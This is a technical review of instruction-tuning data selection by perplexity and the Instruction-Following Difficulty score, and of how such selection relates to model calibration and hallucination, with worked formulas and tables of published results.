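# Selecting Instruction-Tuning Data by Perplexity and Instruction Difficulty: Effects on Calibration and Hallucination

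## Background: instruction tuning, perplexity and calibration

Instruction tuning is the supervised training of a pretrained language model on pairs of instructions and target responses. Before tuning, the model (the "base model") continues whatever text it receives; afterwards it answers questions and carries out requests. In each training step, the optimiser raises the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the target response. The instruction serves as context and usually adds nothing to the training loss.

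Developers often train on only part of the large pools of data they have. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tests selection methods on pools of up to 5.8 million examples. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, describe instruction datasets as often redundant and full of low-quality samples. Training on more data takes more time and computing (*Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, 2025), and it doesn't always produce a better model. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained on 3.5% of a dataset and beat training on all of it by an average of 0.71% across four datasets.

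Choosing the examples also takes work. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) sorts most existing methods into quality filters and influence scores, which estimate how much training on an example would help with a target task. Influence scores can require so much computing that *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* left one such method, LESS, out of its largest comparison. Scores based on likelihood need less computing, since a language model reads each example only once or twice, and they require no grading. The two main ones are perplexity and the Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) score, which compares how predictable a response is with and without its instruction. Both are calculated from the probabilities of individual tokens.

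### Loss and perplexity

At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Take an instruction *x* and a response *y* of *T* tokens. The loss is the average negative log-probability per token, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

$$L(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\big(L(y \mid x)\big)$$

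Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position *t*, and the logarithm is natural. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the same definition for text without an instruction.

Suppose the instruction asks for the capital of Australia and the target response has four tokens, "It", "is", "Canberra" and a full stop. The model gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5. The product, 0.01, is the probability of the whole response. The negative logarithms are 1.386, 0.223, 2.303 and 0.693, which add up to 4.605, so the loss is 4.605 / 4 = 1.151 and the perplexity is about 3.16. This is roughly the perplexity of an even choice among three tokens at each step. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1. The name of the city accounts for only half of the 4.605, and the rest comes from wording and punctuation.

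The inverse of this perplexity, 0.316, is the geometric mean of the four token probabilities. In research on confidence, this quantity is called length-normalised sequence probability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists it among the standard ways to measure a model's confidence from its output. Data selection uses the same arithmetic, but on a response that someone else supplied rather than one the model generated.

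### What counts as confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways. The most direct is the probability the model assigns to its answer, which may be a single letter such as "B" in a multiple-choice test or a longer answer, whose probability is often normalised by length.

Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers, because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", split the probability between them. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, instead measured agreement among samples. They drew 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7.

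To measure stated confidence, the experimenter asks the model for a number ("80% sure") or a phrase ("fairly high") and takes the reply at face value. Stated confidence, along with hedges and refusals, is what users see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that the measures aren't interchangeable, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

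### Calibration, accuracy and hallucination

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

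$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

With ten answers that fall into three bins, the calculation looks like this:

| Confidence in the bin | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.17, or 17 percentage points. The model is overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the third. ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so it does not show whether overconfidence or underconfidence dominates.

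ECE also depends on the choice of bins. In addition, a model that gave every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy would have an ECE close to zero, even though its confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

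Calibration differs from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always has a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Calibration also differs from the rate of hallucination, meaning fluent statements that are false or unsupported. If that model answered 1,000 factual questions, it would make 300 false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues mathematically that language models which predict text well should hallucinate at some rate even if their training data contains no factual errors.

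The hallucination rate also depends on how often a model answers. A model that replies "I don't know" to every hard question hallucinates less without having learned any more facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that current training and testing encourage models to guess by rewarding guesses more than admissions of uncertainty. So a change in the training data could reduce hallucination and make calibration worse, or do the opposite, and researchers have to measure both.

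### What instruction tuning does to calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia questions, measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers. Nearly all base models that answered directly, without step-by-step reasoning, were well calibrated, and size made little difference. They attribute this to pretraining, which minimises loss. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where it had 70% confidence, lowering those probabilities would lower its loss, so pretraining should already have made this simple adjustment.

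Calibration is usually worse after instruction tuning, at least on multiple-choice tests. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects. They measured confidence by the probability of the answer letter, which they scored for all four options. Mean accuracy rose from 68.1% to 71.8%, while mean ECE roughly tripled, from 0.062 to 0.193. The paper reports the ECE increase as 13.1%, meaning percentage points. Adding the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation, raised mean ECE to 0.220. The effect of tuning varied a lot between models. Without the template, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.080 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.384 in Gemma 3 4B.

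*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) reports a different result for eight pairs. The models sorted 500 requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories, and the probability of the generated label served as confidence. After instruction tuning, ECE rose in five pairs and fell in three. Again in absolute values, it fell from 0.173 to 0.066 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.396 to 0.329 in Llama 3.1 8B, and rose from 0.171 to 0.249 in Mistral 7B. The average over the eight pairs hardly changed (0.209 before, 0.211 after). Low values call for some caution here, because the model with the lowest ECE of all 41 in the study got only 3% of the requests right and had similarly low confidence.

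The two results are easier to reconcile when we consider whether each base model was overconfident or underconfident. Llama 3.1 8B got 68.8% of the requests right before tuning, so its error rate was 0.312. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE can't exceed its error rate, because confidence can't exceed 1. The base model's ECE was 0.396, so it must have been underconfident on a good share of the requests, probably because a base model that writes free text spreads its probability over many possible forms of reply. Tuning that raises confidence would bring such a model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

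Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, a science test, Llama 3.1 8B was right 82.2% of the time both before and after tuning, but its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) based on stated confidence fell from 33.0 to 8.5 points, even though the model went from underconfident to overconfident. Across the nine combinations of model pair and benchmark, tuning lowered ECE based on stated confidence in six and raised it in three. Tuning raised ECE based on answer probabilities in all nine.

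Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence was also worse calibrated after tuning. But they asked each model about all four options, three of them wrong, whereas Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen. A general rise in confidence therefore worsens calibration more in the first design. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar split, with calibration worse on many measures in multiple-choice tests and better on some measures outside them. Overall, instruction-tuned models seem to have higher confidence than their base models, but whether ECE gets worse depends on the base model's calibration and on how confidence is defined.

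All of these comparisons are complicated because developers usually put a released "instruct" model through more than supervised training. They often follow it with preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the responses that raters preferred, and sometimes then with reinforcement learning. Data selection for instruction tuning affects only the supervised stage. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the stages by testing public checkpoints from each stage of the Tülu 3 model family on 22,267 factual questions. They counted wrong answers whose mean token probability was 0.95 or higher. Such answers made up 0.28% of the total for the base model, 1.16% after supervised tuning, 2.79% after preference optimisation and 3.83% after reinforcement learning.

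Confident right answers also became more common, so the share of confident answers that were wrong is a fairer measure. Calculated from the paper's numbers, that share is about 4% for the base model, 8% after supervised tuning and 13% at the end. (Under perfect calibration it would be at most 5%.) The paper's tables give inconsistent accuracy and ECE figures for some models, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size. The direction fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that, in a family of Mistral 7B models, the version with supervised tuning alone was better calibrated than the one that had also gone through preference optimisation. Supervised tuning probably causes part of the overconfidence in finished models, perhaps the smaller part.

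Calibration after instruction tuning can depend on the dataset. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, applied supervised tuning alone to the same base models with three different instruction datasets. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.113 after training on Alpaca, 0.050 after Tülu 3 and 0.038 after OpenHermes, while its accuracy stayed between 63.8% and 65.4%. Mistral 7B showed the same order with smaller differences, and Gemma 2 2B had an ECE near 0.35 with every dataset. For two of the three models, the choice of training examples changed calibration a good deal and accuracy only slightly. However, this isn't a test of selection, and the three datasets differ in too many ways to identify what caused the change.

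A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss a change of this kind, and few published evaluations would reveal it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent model families and found no calibration results in any of them. Perplexity filters and the IFD score were designed and tested to produce better answers with less training. But they also change which examples a model learns from, so they may affect its confidence and how often it hallucinates.

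## The IFD score and self-guided selection

*From Quantity to Quality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) score as part of a method called self-guided selection. Li and colleagues computed the scores with a lightly trained copy of the model they were about to tune, so they didn't need an outside judge such as ChatGPT, which the earlier AlpaGasus method had used to grade every example.

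### The procedure

The method starts by briefly training the base model on instruction data. Li and colleagues ran every instruction through the model and averaged its final-layer activations over the tokens to get one vector per instruction. They grouped these vectors into 100 clusters with the k-means algorithm, took 10 examples from each cluster, and trained the base model on the resulting 1,000 examples for one epoch (a single pass). They call the result the "pre-experienced" model.

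This model then reads each response in the dataset twice, once after its instruction and once alone. Each reading yields a loss, and the IFD score is the loss with the instruction divided by the loss without it:

$$\mathrm{IFD}_{\text{loss}}(x,y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}, \qquad L(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

A score of 0.3 means the instruction removes 70% of the loss, and a score close to 1 means it barely changes it. If the score is above 1, the response is less probable with its instruction than without it. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the two don't belong together, and they discard such examples. Of the rest, they keep the highest-scoring, usually the top 5% or 10% of the dataset.

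Finally, they train the original base model on the selected examples for three epochs. They use the pre-experienced model only for scoring. Their main dataset was Alpaca, which has 52,002 examples generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, so 5% is about 2,600.

Typical IFD scores are well below 1. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), which uses IFD to measure task difficulty, reports a mean of 0.64 for its data before the instructions were rewritten and 0.68 afterwards. The top few per cent of a dataset therefore score close to the cut-off.

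The brief training helped but was not essential. Even with no practice examples, the top 10% of Alpaca produced a better model than the full dataset, with ChatGPT as judge. Practice on 100 examples added little, 300 gave a clear improvement, and more than 300 gave no further gain. Choosing the practice examples for diversity, for difficulty or at random made little difference. Scoring with a model already trained on all of Alpaca worked less well, and the selected subsets only roughly matched the full dataset. For their later experiments on LLaMA2, Li and colleagues skipped the practice stage and scored with the base model.

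### Why the score is a ratio

The loss with the instruction is not enough to measure how hard the instruction is to follow, because it can be high simply when the response is an unusual piece of text. Li and colleagues argue that this didn't matter much when models had to learn both knowledge and instruction-following during fine-tuning, but that current models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining and only need to learn to follow instructions. So they treat the loss without the instruction as the difficulty of the text itself, and divide the loss with the instruction by it to isolate the difficulty of following the instruction.

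Their appendix gives both losses for five Alpaca examples. The last column below is calculated from those losses and shows the ratio of perplexities that later papers use.

| Response | Loss with instruction | Loss without | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the coronavirus | 0.696 | 0.761 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Poem about an unseen force | 3.337 | 3.970 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
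| Summary of a conversation about car maintenance | 0.599 | 1.667 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| "Frustration", as the emotion in a tweet | 0.601 | 6.593 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Opening line of *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.026 | 0.497 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

(For the poem, the paper prints a score of 0.928, which doesn't match its printed losses. They give 0.84.)

Li and colleagues present the coronavirus text and the poem as good training examples and the other three as poor ones. The poem is hard to predict with or without the instruction, which reduces its loss by only 16%. The coronavirus text is easy to predict in both cases, so a high IFD score doesn't mean that a response is hard to predict. This is the main difference between IFD and perplexity as selection criteria.

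A response that restates its question tends to have a high IFD score whether or not the task is difficult for the model, because its first few words make the topic plain and leave the instruction little to add. In the coronavirus example, the instruction is "Give a brief description of the coronavirus" and the response begins by stating that coronavirus is a type of virus. This overlap is a simpler explanation than Li and colleagues' conclusion that the model is poor at following the instruction.

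### Losses or perplexities

A different formula has since spread under the same name. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, a follow-up by the same lead author that scores examples with the small model GPT-2, describe IFD as a comparison of "losses or perplexities" and then define it with perplexities:

$$\mathrm{IFD}_{\text{ppl}}(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)} = \exp\big(L(y \mid x) - L(y)\big)$$

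Han and Huang use this version too, as do Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, and Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*. The two formulas agree on which examples to discard, since both exceed 1 exactly when the instruction raises the loss. They can disagree about the order of everything else. Suppose one response has a loss of 1.0 with its instruction and 2.0 without, and another has losses of 0.16 and 0.40:

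| Loss with instruction | Loss without | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

A developer who could keep only one of the two responses would choose the one with losses of 1.0 and 2.0 under the original formula and the other under the perplexity formula. The choices differ because the loss ratio depends on the *share* of the loss that the instruction removes (50% and 60% here), while the perplexity ratio depends on the *amount* it removes (1.0 and 0.24 per token).

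The same thing happens with Li and colleagues' own examples. The line from *Pride and Prejudice* has the lowest of the five scores by loss, because the instruction removes 95% of an already small loss (0.497). By perplexity it has the second highest, well above the summary about car maintenance. A loss can't fall below zero, so no instruction could have brought the line's perplexity ratio below exp(−0.497), or 0.61. The perplexity formula gives a fairly high score to any response that the model can predict well without the instruction, including text it has memorised. Selecting "by IFD" may therefore produce noticeably different training examples in different papers.

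The perplexity version has a neat interpretation in terms of pointwise mutual information (PMI), a standard measure of how strongly two things go together. For an instruction and a response, PMI is the logarithm of how many times more probable the response becomes once the model has seen the instruction:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x;y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} = T\,\big(L(y) - L(y \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{IFD}_{\text{ppl}} = \exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{PMI}(x;y)}{T}\right)$$

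So a high score means low PMI per token. A score of 0.37 corresponds to a PMI of 1 per token, so the instruction makes each token about 2.7 times as probable on (geometric) average. With a score of 0.79, the factor is only 1.27. Li and colleagues mention in general terms that the score is related to PMI, and Lei and colleagues treat the logarithm of the perplexity ratio as an estimate of mutual information. The loss version also uses PMI, but divides it by the total negative log-probability of the response instead of by its length.

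Dividing by length should tend to give long responses higher scores, other things being equal. Suppose an instruction raises the total log-probability of a response by 10. The perplexity ratio is 0.37 if the response has 10 tokens and 0.90 if it has 100. Real instructions probably contribute more in total to longer responses, but much of their effect comes early, before the topic is clear from the response itself.

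### Which tasks get high and low scores

Li and colleagues extracted the main verb and its object from each Alpaca instruction and counted the most common pairs at each end of the IFD ranking. In the top 5%, the most common pairs were "write story" (119 examples), "generate story" (98), "generate list" (66) and "explain concept" (48). Essays, posts and poems were also common. In the bottom 5%, the most common were "rewrite sentence" (155), "edit sentence" (89), "change sentence" (37) and "classify sentence" (36). Conversion and translation were slightly less common.

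The formula explains this pattern. In an editing task, the response repeats most of a sentence that the instruction already contains, so the instruction removes most of the loss. In a classification task, the instruction narrows the response to a few labels. A request for a story leaves the plot, names and wording open, so even a very capable model couldn't predict much of the particular story in the dataset. Li and colleagues read the pattern as evidence that IFD finds instructions that demand creativity and deep understanding. It seems at least as fair to say that the score measures how open-ended a task is.

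ChatGPT also rated 100 instructions from each end of the IFD ranking. Those with high IFD scores were rated higher for scope, complexity, depth and required knowledge, and lower for clarity and simplicity. Both ends include factual material. In the bottom 5%, it includes questions with one-line answers, such as the three primary colours or the main mountain ranges of the United States. In the top 5%, it includes longer expositions, such as an account of the components of Java or a list of the types of bias in machine learning. A model tuned on the selected subset would therefore be trained on fewer short factual answers and more paragraphs that each contain many factual statements.

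The selection is also narrow. When Li and colleagues plotted the instructions by similarity, the top and bottom 5% fell into clearly separate regions, which they note goes against the usual advice to select for diversity. *ProDS* (2025) makes the same observation and reports that IFD's top 5% lies further from the instructions in a WizardLM test set than ProDS's selection does, with an average distance of 85.85 against 67.13. ProDS has an advantage in this comparison because it selects with the target tasks in mind. The distances are also only a rough guide, because they come from a two-dimensional projection (t-SNE) that distorts long distances.

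### Results with 5% of Alpaca

Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the top 5% of Alpaca and compared it with the official Alpaca model, which was trained from the same base model on all of the data. They used five test sets with about 1,000 instructions in total, and GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. The model trained on 5% won more often than it lost. Three people then compared answers to 100 of the instructions, and the majority decided each case. The 5% model won 49, tied 25 and lost 26.

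A gap that large is unlikely to be chance (a sign test on the 75 decided cases gives a *p*-value of about 0.01). The evidence from a second dataset, WizardLM, is weaker. The model trained on its top 10% had 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses against the model trained on the full dataset, which is compatible with no difference. Even so, matching the full dataset's performance with a tenth of the data would be useful.

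The gains varied by task. On the maths questions in the WizardLM test set, the model trained on 5% of Alpaca won 21% of comparisons and lost 42%, and on code generation it won 28% and lost 39%. Li and colleagues suspect that 7B base models are weak in these areas and need more examples.

Results on standard benchmarks were also mixed. In the table, ARC is a test of school science, and AlpacaEval is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

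| Base model | Training data | ARC | MMLU | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | All of Alpaca | 42.65 | 41.73 | 39.55 | 26.46 |
| LLaMA-7B | Top 5% by IFD | 53.92 | 36.51 | 38.33 | 34.74 |
| LLaMA2-7B | All of Alpaca | 54.35 | 47.02 | 40.98 | 27.75 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Top 5% by IFD | 57.94 | 44.19 | 40.62 | 36.78 |
| LLaMA2-13B | All of Alpaca | 57.59 | 54.05 | 41.49 | 35.00 |
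| LLaMA2-13B | Top 5% by IFD | 62.37 | 55.65 | 42.82 | 46.82 |

AlpacaEval scores, which measure preference, rose by 8 to 12 points for all three models. MMLU scores, which measure knowledge, fell by 5.2 points for LLaMA-7B and 2.8 for LLaMA2-7B, and rose by 1.6 for LLaMA2-13B. TruthfulQA scores moved in the same directions as MMLU, but by less. Perhaps fewer examples are needed to elicit a larger model's knowledge, but three models are too few to tell. With WizardLM data, LLaMA-7B again scored lower on both MMLU (37.75 to 33.08) and TruthfulQA (42.90 to 41.41).

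TruthfulQA is weak evidence about both calibration and hallucination. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions, and the reported score is an accuracy, which doesn't depend on confidence. Two models that each answer 40% of the questions correctly get the same score, even if one has an average confidence of 0.4 and the other 0.9. The benchmark is closer to a test of hallucination, but it covers popular errors and not, for example, invented details about obscure people. LLaMA-7B's drop of 1.22 points is also only about ten questions.

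### Comparisons with other 5% subsets

To test whether the IFD score was responsible for the results, Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on 5% subsets of Alpaca chosen in four other ways. One subset was random, and they sampled another from clusters of instructions to get diversity alone. The third contained the examples with the lowest IFD scores, and the fourth contained those with the highest loss given the instruction, which are also those with the highest perplexity.

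| 5% subset | Average of four benchmarks | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Human comparison: high-IFD model's wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High IFD | 52.06 | 36.51 | 38.33 | – |
| Random | 50.61 | 32.90 | 36.67 | 58 / 23 / 19 |
| Diverse | 49.48 | 29.19 | 36.04 | 61 / 21 / 18 |
| Low IFD | 50.77 | 34.83 | 35.25 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| High loss | 47.51 | 35.41 | 26.67 | 76 / 15 / 9 |

The human judges clearly preferred the high-IFD model to every alternative. The table also shows that training on a random 5% of Alpaca lowered MMLU more than training on the high-IFD data did, from 41.73 to 32.90. The loss therefore probably comes from having less data, and selecting by IFD recovered some of it.

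The benchmark average should be read with more caution. The high-IFD model averages 1.85 points more than the official Alpaca model, mainly because it scores 11.3 points higher on ARC. But the low-IFD model matches its ARC score (53.92), and the randomly selected subset does almost as well (53.52), so the ARC gain doesn't depend on the IFD score. It may come from training on less of Alpaca, or from something particular to the official model.

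The high-loss subset scored 26.67 on TruthfulQA, almost 12 points below the high-IFD subset and 10 below the random one. This is the largest difference between subsets on any benchmark. High-loss responses may contain facts the model hasn't learned, and training on them may encourage unfounded statements. But these responses may also be wrong, garbled or oddly formatted, and the experiment can't separate these causes. The result does support dividing by the loss without the instruction, at least compared with selecting the responses with the highest perplexity.

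The model trained on the low-IFD subset had a slightly higher benchmark average than the one trained on the random subset, yet it lost to the high-IFD model by 87 to 5 in the human comparison. Length probably explains a good part of this. Many low-IFD responses are a single sentence or word, so a model trained on them presumably learns to answer briefly, which hurts it much more when people compare written answers than on a multiple-choice test. Judge models are also known to prefer longer answers, and the 2023 AlpacaEval results don't correct for this.

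Fu and colleagues later used a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for response length. They trained newer models on 5% of Alpaca-GPT-4, which pairs Alpaca's instructions with responses by GPT-4. Compared with training on the full dataset, selection by IFD raised the length-corrected win rate of Qwen-2.5-7B from 8.81% to 16.01% but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B from 9.10% to 8.20%. Qwen's gain means that length can't explain the whole effect, though the preference results from 2023 likely overstate the benefit of IFD selection.

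### T-SHIRT: scoring individual tokens

Fu and colleagues wanted to fix two weaknesses of the IFD score. It averages over all the tokens in a response, including many unrelated to the instruction, and it can change a lot when the wording changes slightly.

For the first problem, they write the perplexity ratio in terms of the change in each token's log-probability:

$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}), \qquad \mathrm{IFD}_{\text{ppl}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t\right)$$

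If a response mentions a famous scientist and continues with "Albert", a model will predict "Einstein" with or without the instruction, so Δ for that token is close to zero. In Alpaca-GPT-4, about 22% of response tokens had a Δ between −0.01 and 0.01 when the scoring model was GPT-2, and about 28% did with Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen-2.5-7B. A response made entirely of such tokens would score about 0.99 and rank at the top, even though it teaches the model almost nothing about following the instruction.

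Their replacement, selective IFD, ranks all response tokens in the dataset by the size of Δ, whether positive or negative, and averages over only the top 50% or 75%. If 90 of a response's 100 tokens have a Δ of 0 and 10 have a Δ of 1, the mean is 0.1 and the ordinary score is 0.90. Counting only the 10 affected tokens raises the mean to 1 and lowers the score to 0.37. If half the tokens instead have a Δ of 1.1 and half have −0.9, the ordinary score is also 0.90, and the selective score is the same because every token counts. Selective IFD thus shifts selection towards responses where the instruction makes some tokens more likely and others less likely, and away from those where it hardly matters.

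The second problem shows up in an example that asks for the average of four integers. When Fu and colleagues replaced "average" with "mean", both the IFD score and selective IFD dropped sharply. To address this, they add small random noise to the vectors that represent each example's tokens, compute selective IFD for 30 noisy copies, and record the mean and variance. To select 2,600 examples, they take the 5,200 with the highest means and then keep the half with the lowest variance.

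The test of the full method, T-SHIRT, used 5% of Alpaca-GPT-4, and GPT-2 scored the data for both T-SHIRT and IFD. The figures are averages over eight benchmarks, and T-SHIRT's come from the better of two settings.

| Selection | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 42.23 | 52.50 |
| Longest responses | 46.82 | 56.88 |
| IFD | 46.94 | 56.81 |
| T-SHIRT | 47.71 | 57.60 |

T-SHIRT improved on IFD by about 0.8 points for each model. The gap between the full dataset and all three selections is much larger, and much of it comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.75 with all the data and 51.63 with IFD. On TruthfulQA, the same model scored 53.32 with the full dataset, 54.23 with IFD and 57.09 with the better T-SHIRT setting. These scores are again accuracies and don't measure calibration.

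Choosing the longest responses requires no language model and worked about as well as IFD, slightly worse for Llama and slightly better for Qwen. A developer should therefore compare against length before crediting IFD with an improvement. The similar results don't prove that IFD only measures length, since two different subsets can produce similar averages. T-SHIRT needs modest extra computation, taking about 40 minutes on one graphics processor for the 52,000 examples, compared with 12 minutes for IFD.

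### The cut-off at 1

Recent work still uses the original method with few changes. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, applied it to Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They started with about 27,000 pairs of a design request and its code. GPT-4o wrote a test for each pair, and they discarded pairs whose code failed its test in simulation. They trained a base model briefly on 10 examples from each of 100 clusters (for three epochs instead of one), computed the IFD score, a ratio of losses, for every remaining pair, and discarded pairs that scored 1 or more. They then clustered the surviving pairs by text and code structure and took the highest-scoring pairs from each cluster, in proportion to its size.

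Training on 20–25% of the data raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved at the first attempt from 37.20% to 44.08%, averaged over three benchmarks. This gain comes from the whole procedure, so we can't tell from it how much the cut-off contributed. Shen and colleagues describe the cut-off as "parameter-free" because it follows from the definition of the score and doesn't need tuning on a validation set. The instruction makes the code easier to predict when the score is below 1 and harder to predict when it is above 1.

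The cut-off at 1 doesn't reliably remove faulty examples. The method discards examples that score above 1 as probably faulty, then prefers the highest-scoring ones that remain. A mismatched response can easily score 0.98, since even an unrelated instruction may reveal the response's language, format or general subject. And if replacing one word with a synonym can shift a score sharply, some examples will fall on the wrong side of the cut-off by chance. Lei and colleagues also object that a high score can mean either a hard task or a faulty response, and on noisy synthetic code the examples that IFD selected did worse than a random subset. Shen and colleagues reduce this risk by running the code before they score it, but most instruction data can't be tested this way.

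In *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation*, Chay-intr, Harnchang and colleagues (2026) applied the cut-off to a much larger dataset. They scored 17.85 million translation examples with a briefly trained Qwen3.5-4B, discarded those with scores of 1 or more, and kept the top tenth of the rest, about 1.75 million. They also filtered the practice data, drawing it only from examples in the middle half of the perplexity range to avoid both trivial and noisy text.

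## Perplexity filters and small scoring models

The IFD score corrects perplexity for how hard a response is to predict without its instruction. A simpler filter ranks examples by uncorrected perplexity. Its designer has to choose which part of the ranking to keep and which model computes the perplexity. Both choices affect how much of the selected data the target model has already learned.

### Which part of the ranking to keep

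Some filters keep the examples with the highest perplexity because a surprising response gives a model more to learn. *SPICE* (2026) uses one such filter, which keeps the top 10%, as a baseline. But a response can also be surprising because it is wrong or garbled. Keeping low-perplexity examples avoids most of these responses, though the model may learn little from text it could nearly have written itself. The "Mid-PPL" filter, which Shu and colleagues used as a baseline, compromises by keeping the 30th to 60th percentiles.

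*Instruction Mining* (Cao, Kang and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to predict data quality, tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 129 training sets of 1,000 examples each, mixed from four datasets in varying proportions. It measured each tuned model's loss on test instructions with responses by GPT-4, then looked for the best linear rule to predict that loss from nine properties of the training data, including perplexity and length. The final rule leaves out perplexity and uses a reward model's score and ratings of how natural, coherent and understandable the responses are. A linear rule would miss any advantage of mid-range perplexity, though.

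Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the three options directly in *InstructDiff*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a tenth of 10,000 maths examples and Llama 3 8B on a tenth of 10,000 Alpaca examples. The maths column below averages five benchmarks. The other two columns show win rates on general instructions, with the AlpacaEval figures corrected for length.

| Training data | Maths | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
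|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 examples | 27.05 | 8.15 | 1.70 |
| Lowest perplexity | 27.04 | 9.20 | 2.12 |
| Middle perplexity | 25.65 | 7.25 | 2.51 |
| Highest perplexity | 22.83 | 9.72 | 1.54 |
| Longest responses | 18.78 | 11.04 | 2.91 |

Lower perplexity was clearly better for maths, but results on general instructions followed no consistent order. On AlpacaEval, the lowest- and highest-perplexity selections differed by about four of the 805 instructions. Choosing the longest responses beat every perplexity filter on general instructions but did worst on maths, so a selection rule that works for one kind of data can do badly on another.

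Su and colleagues also ranked examples by entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each token, regardless of which token comes next. Low entropy means the model is confident. The lowest-entropy examples gave better results than the lowest-perplexity ones in both domains (29.80 against 27.04 for maths). Briefly tuning the model on random examples lowered entropy on almost all the general and medical examples but raised it on about half of the maths examples. Entropy alone can't show whether calibration improved, but the effect of tuning on confidence evidently varies with the type of task, even without data selection.

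Zhang and Gross (2026), in *PPL-Factory*, argue that the best part of the ranking also depends on how much data the developer will keep. To keep a large share, they choose the easier examples, which avoids noisy outliers. For a smaller share they choose from the middle of the ranking, and for a very small one they draw at random from a middle band so that the subset doesn't become too narrow. For maths they calculate the loss separately for the reasoning and the final answer, and give the answer half the weight of the reasoning. Training on 10% of the data beat training on all of it by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 4.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

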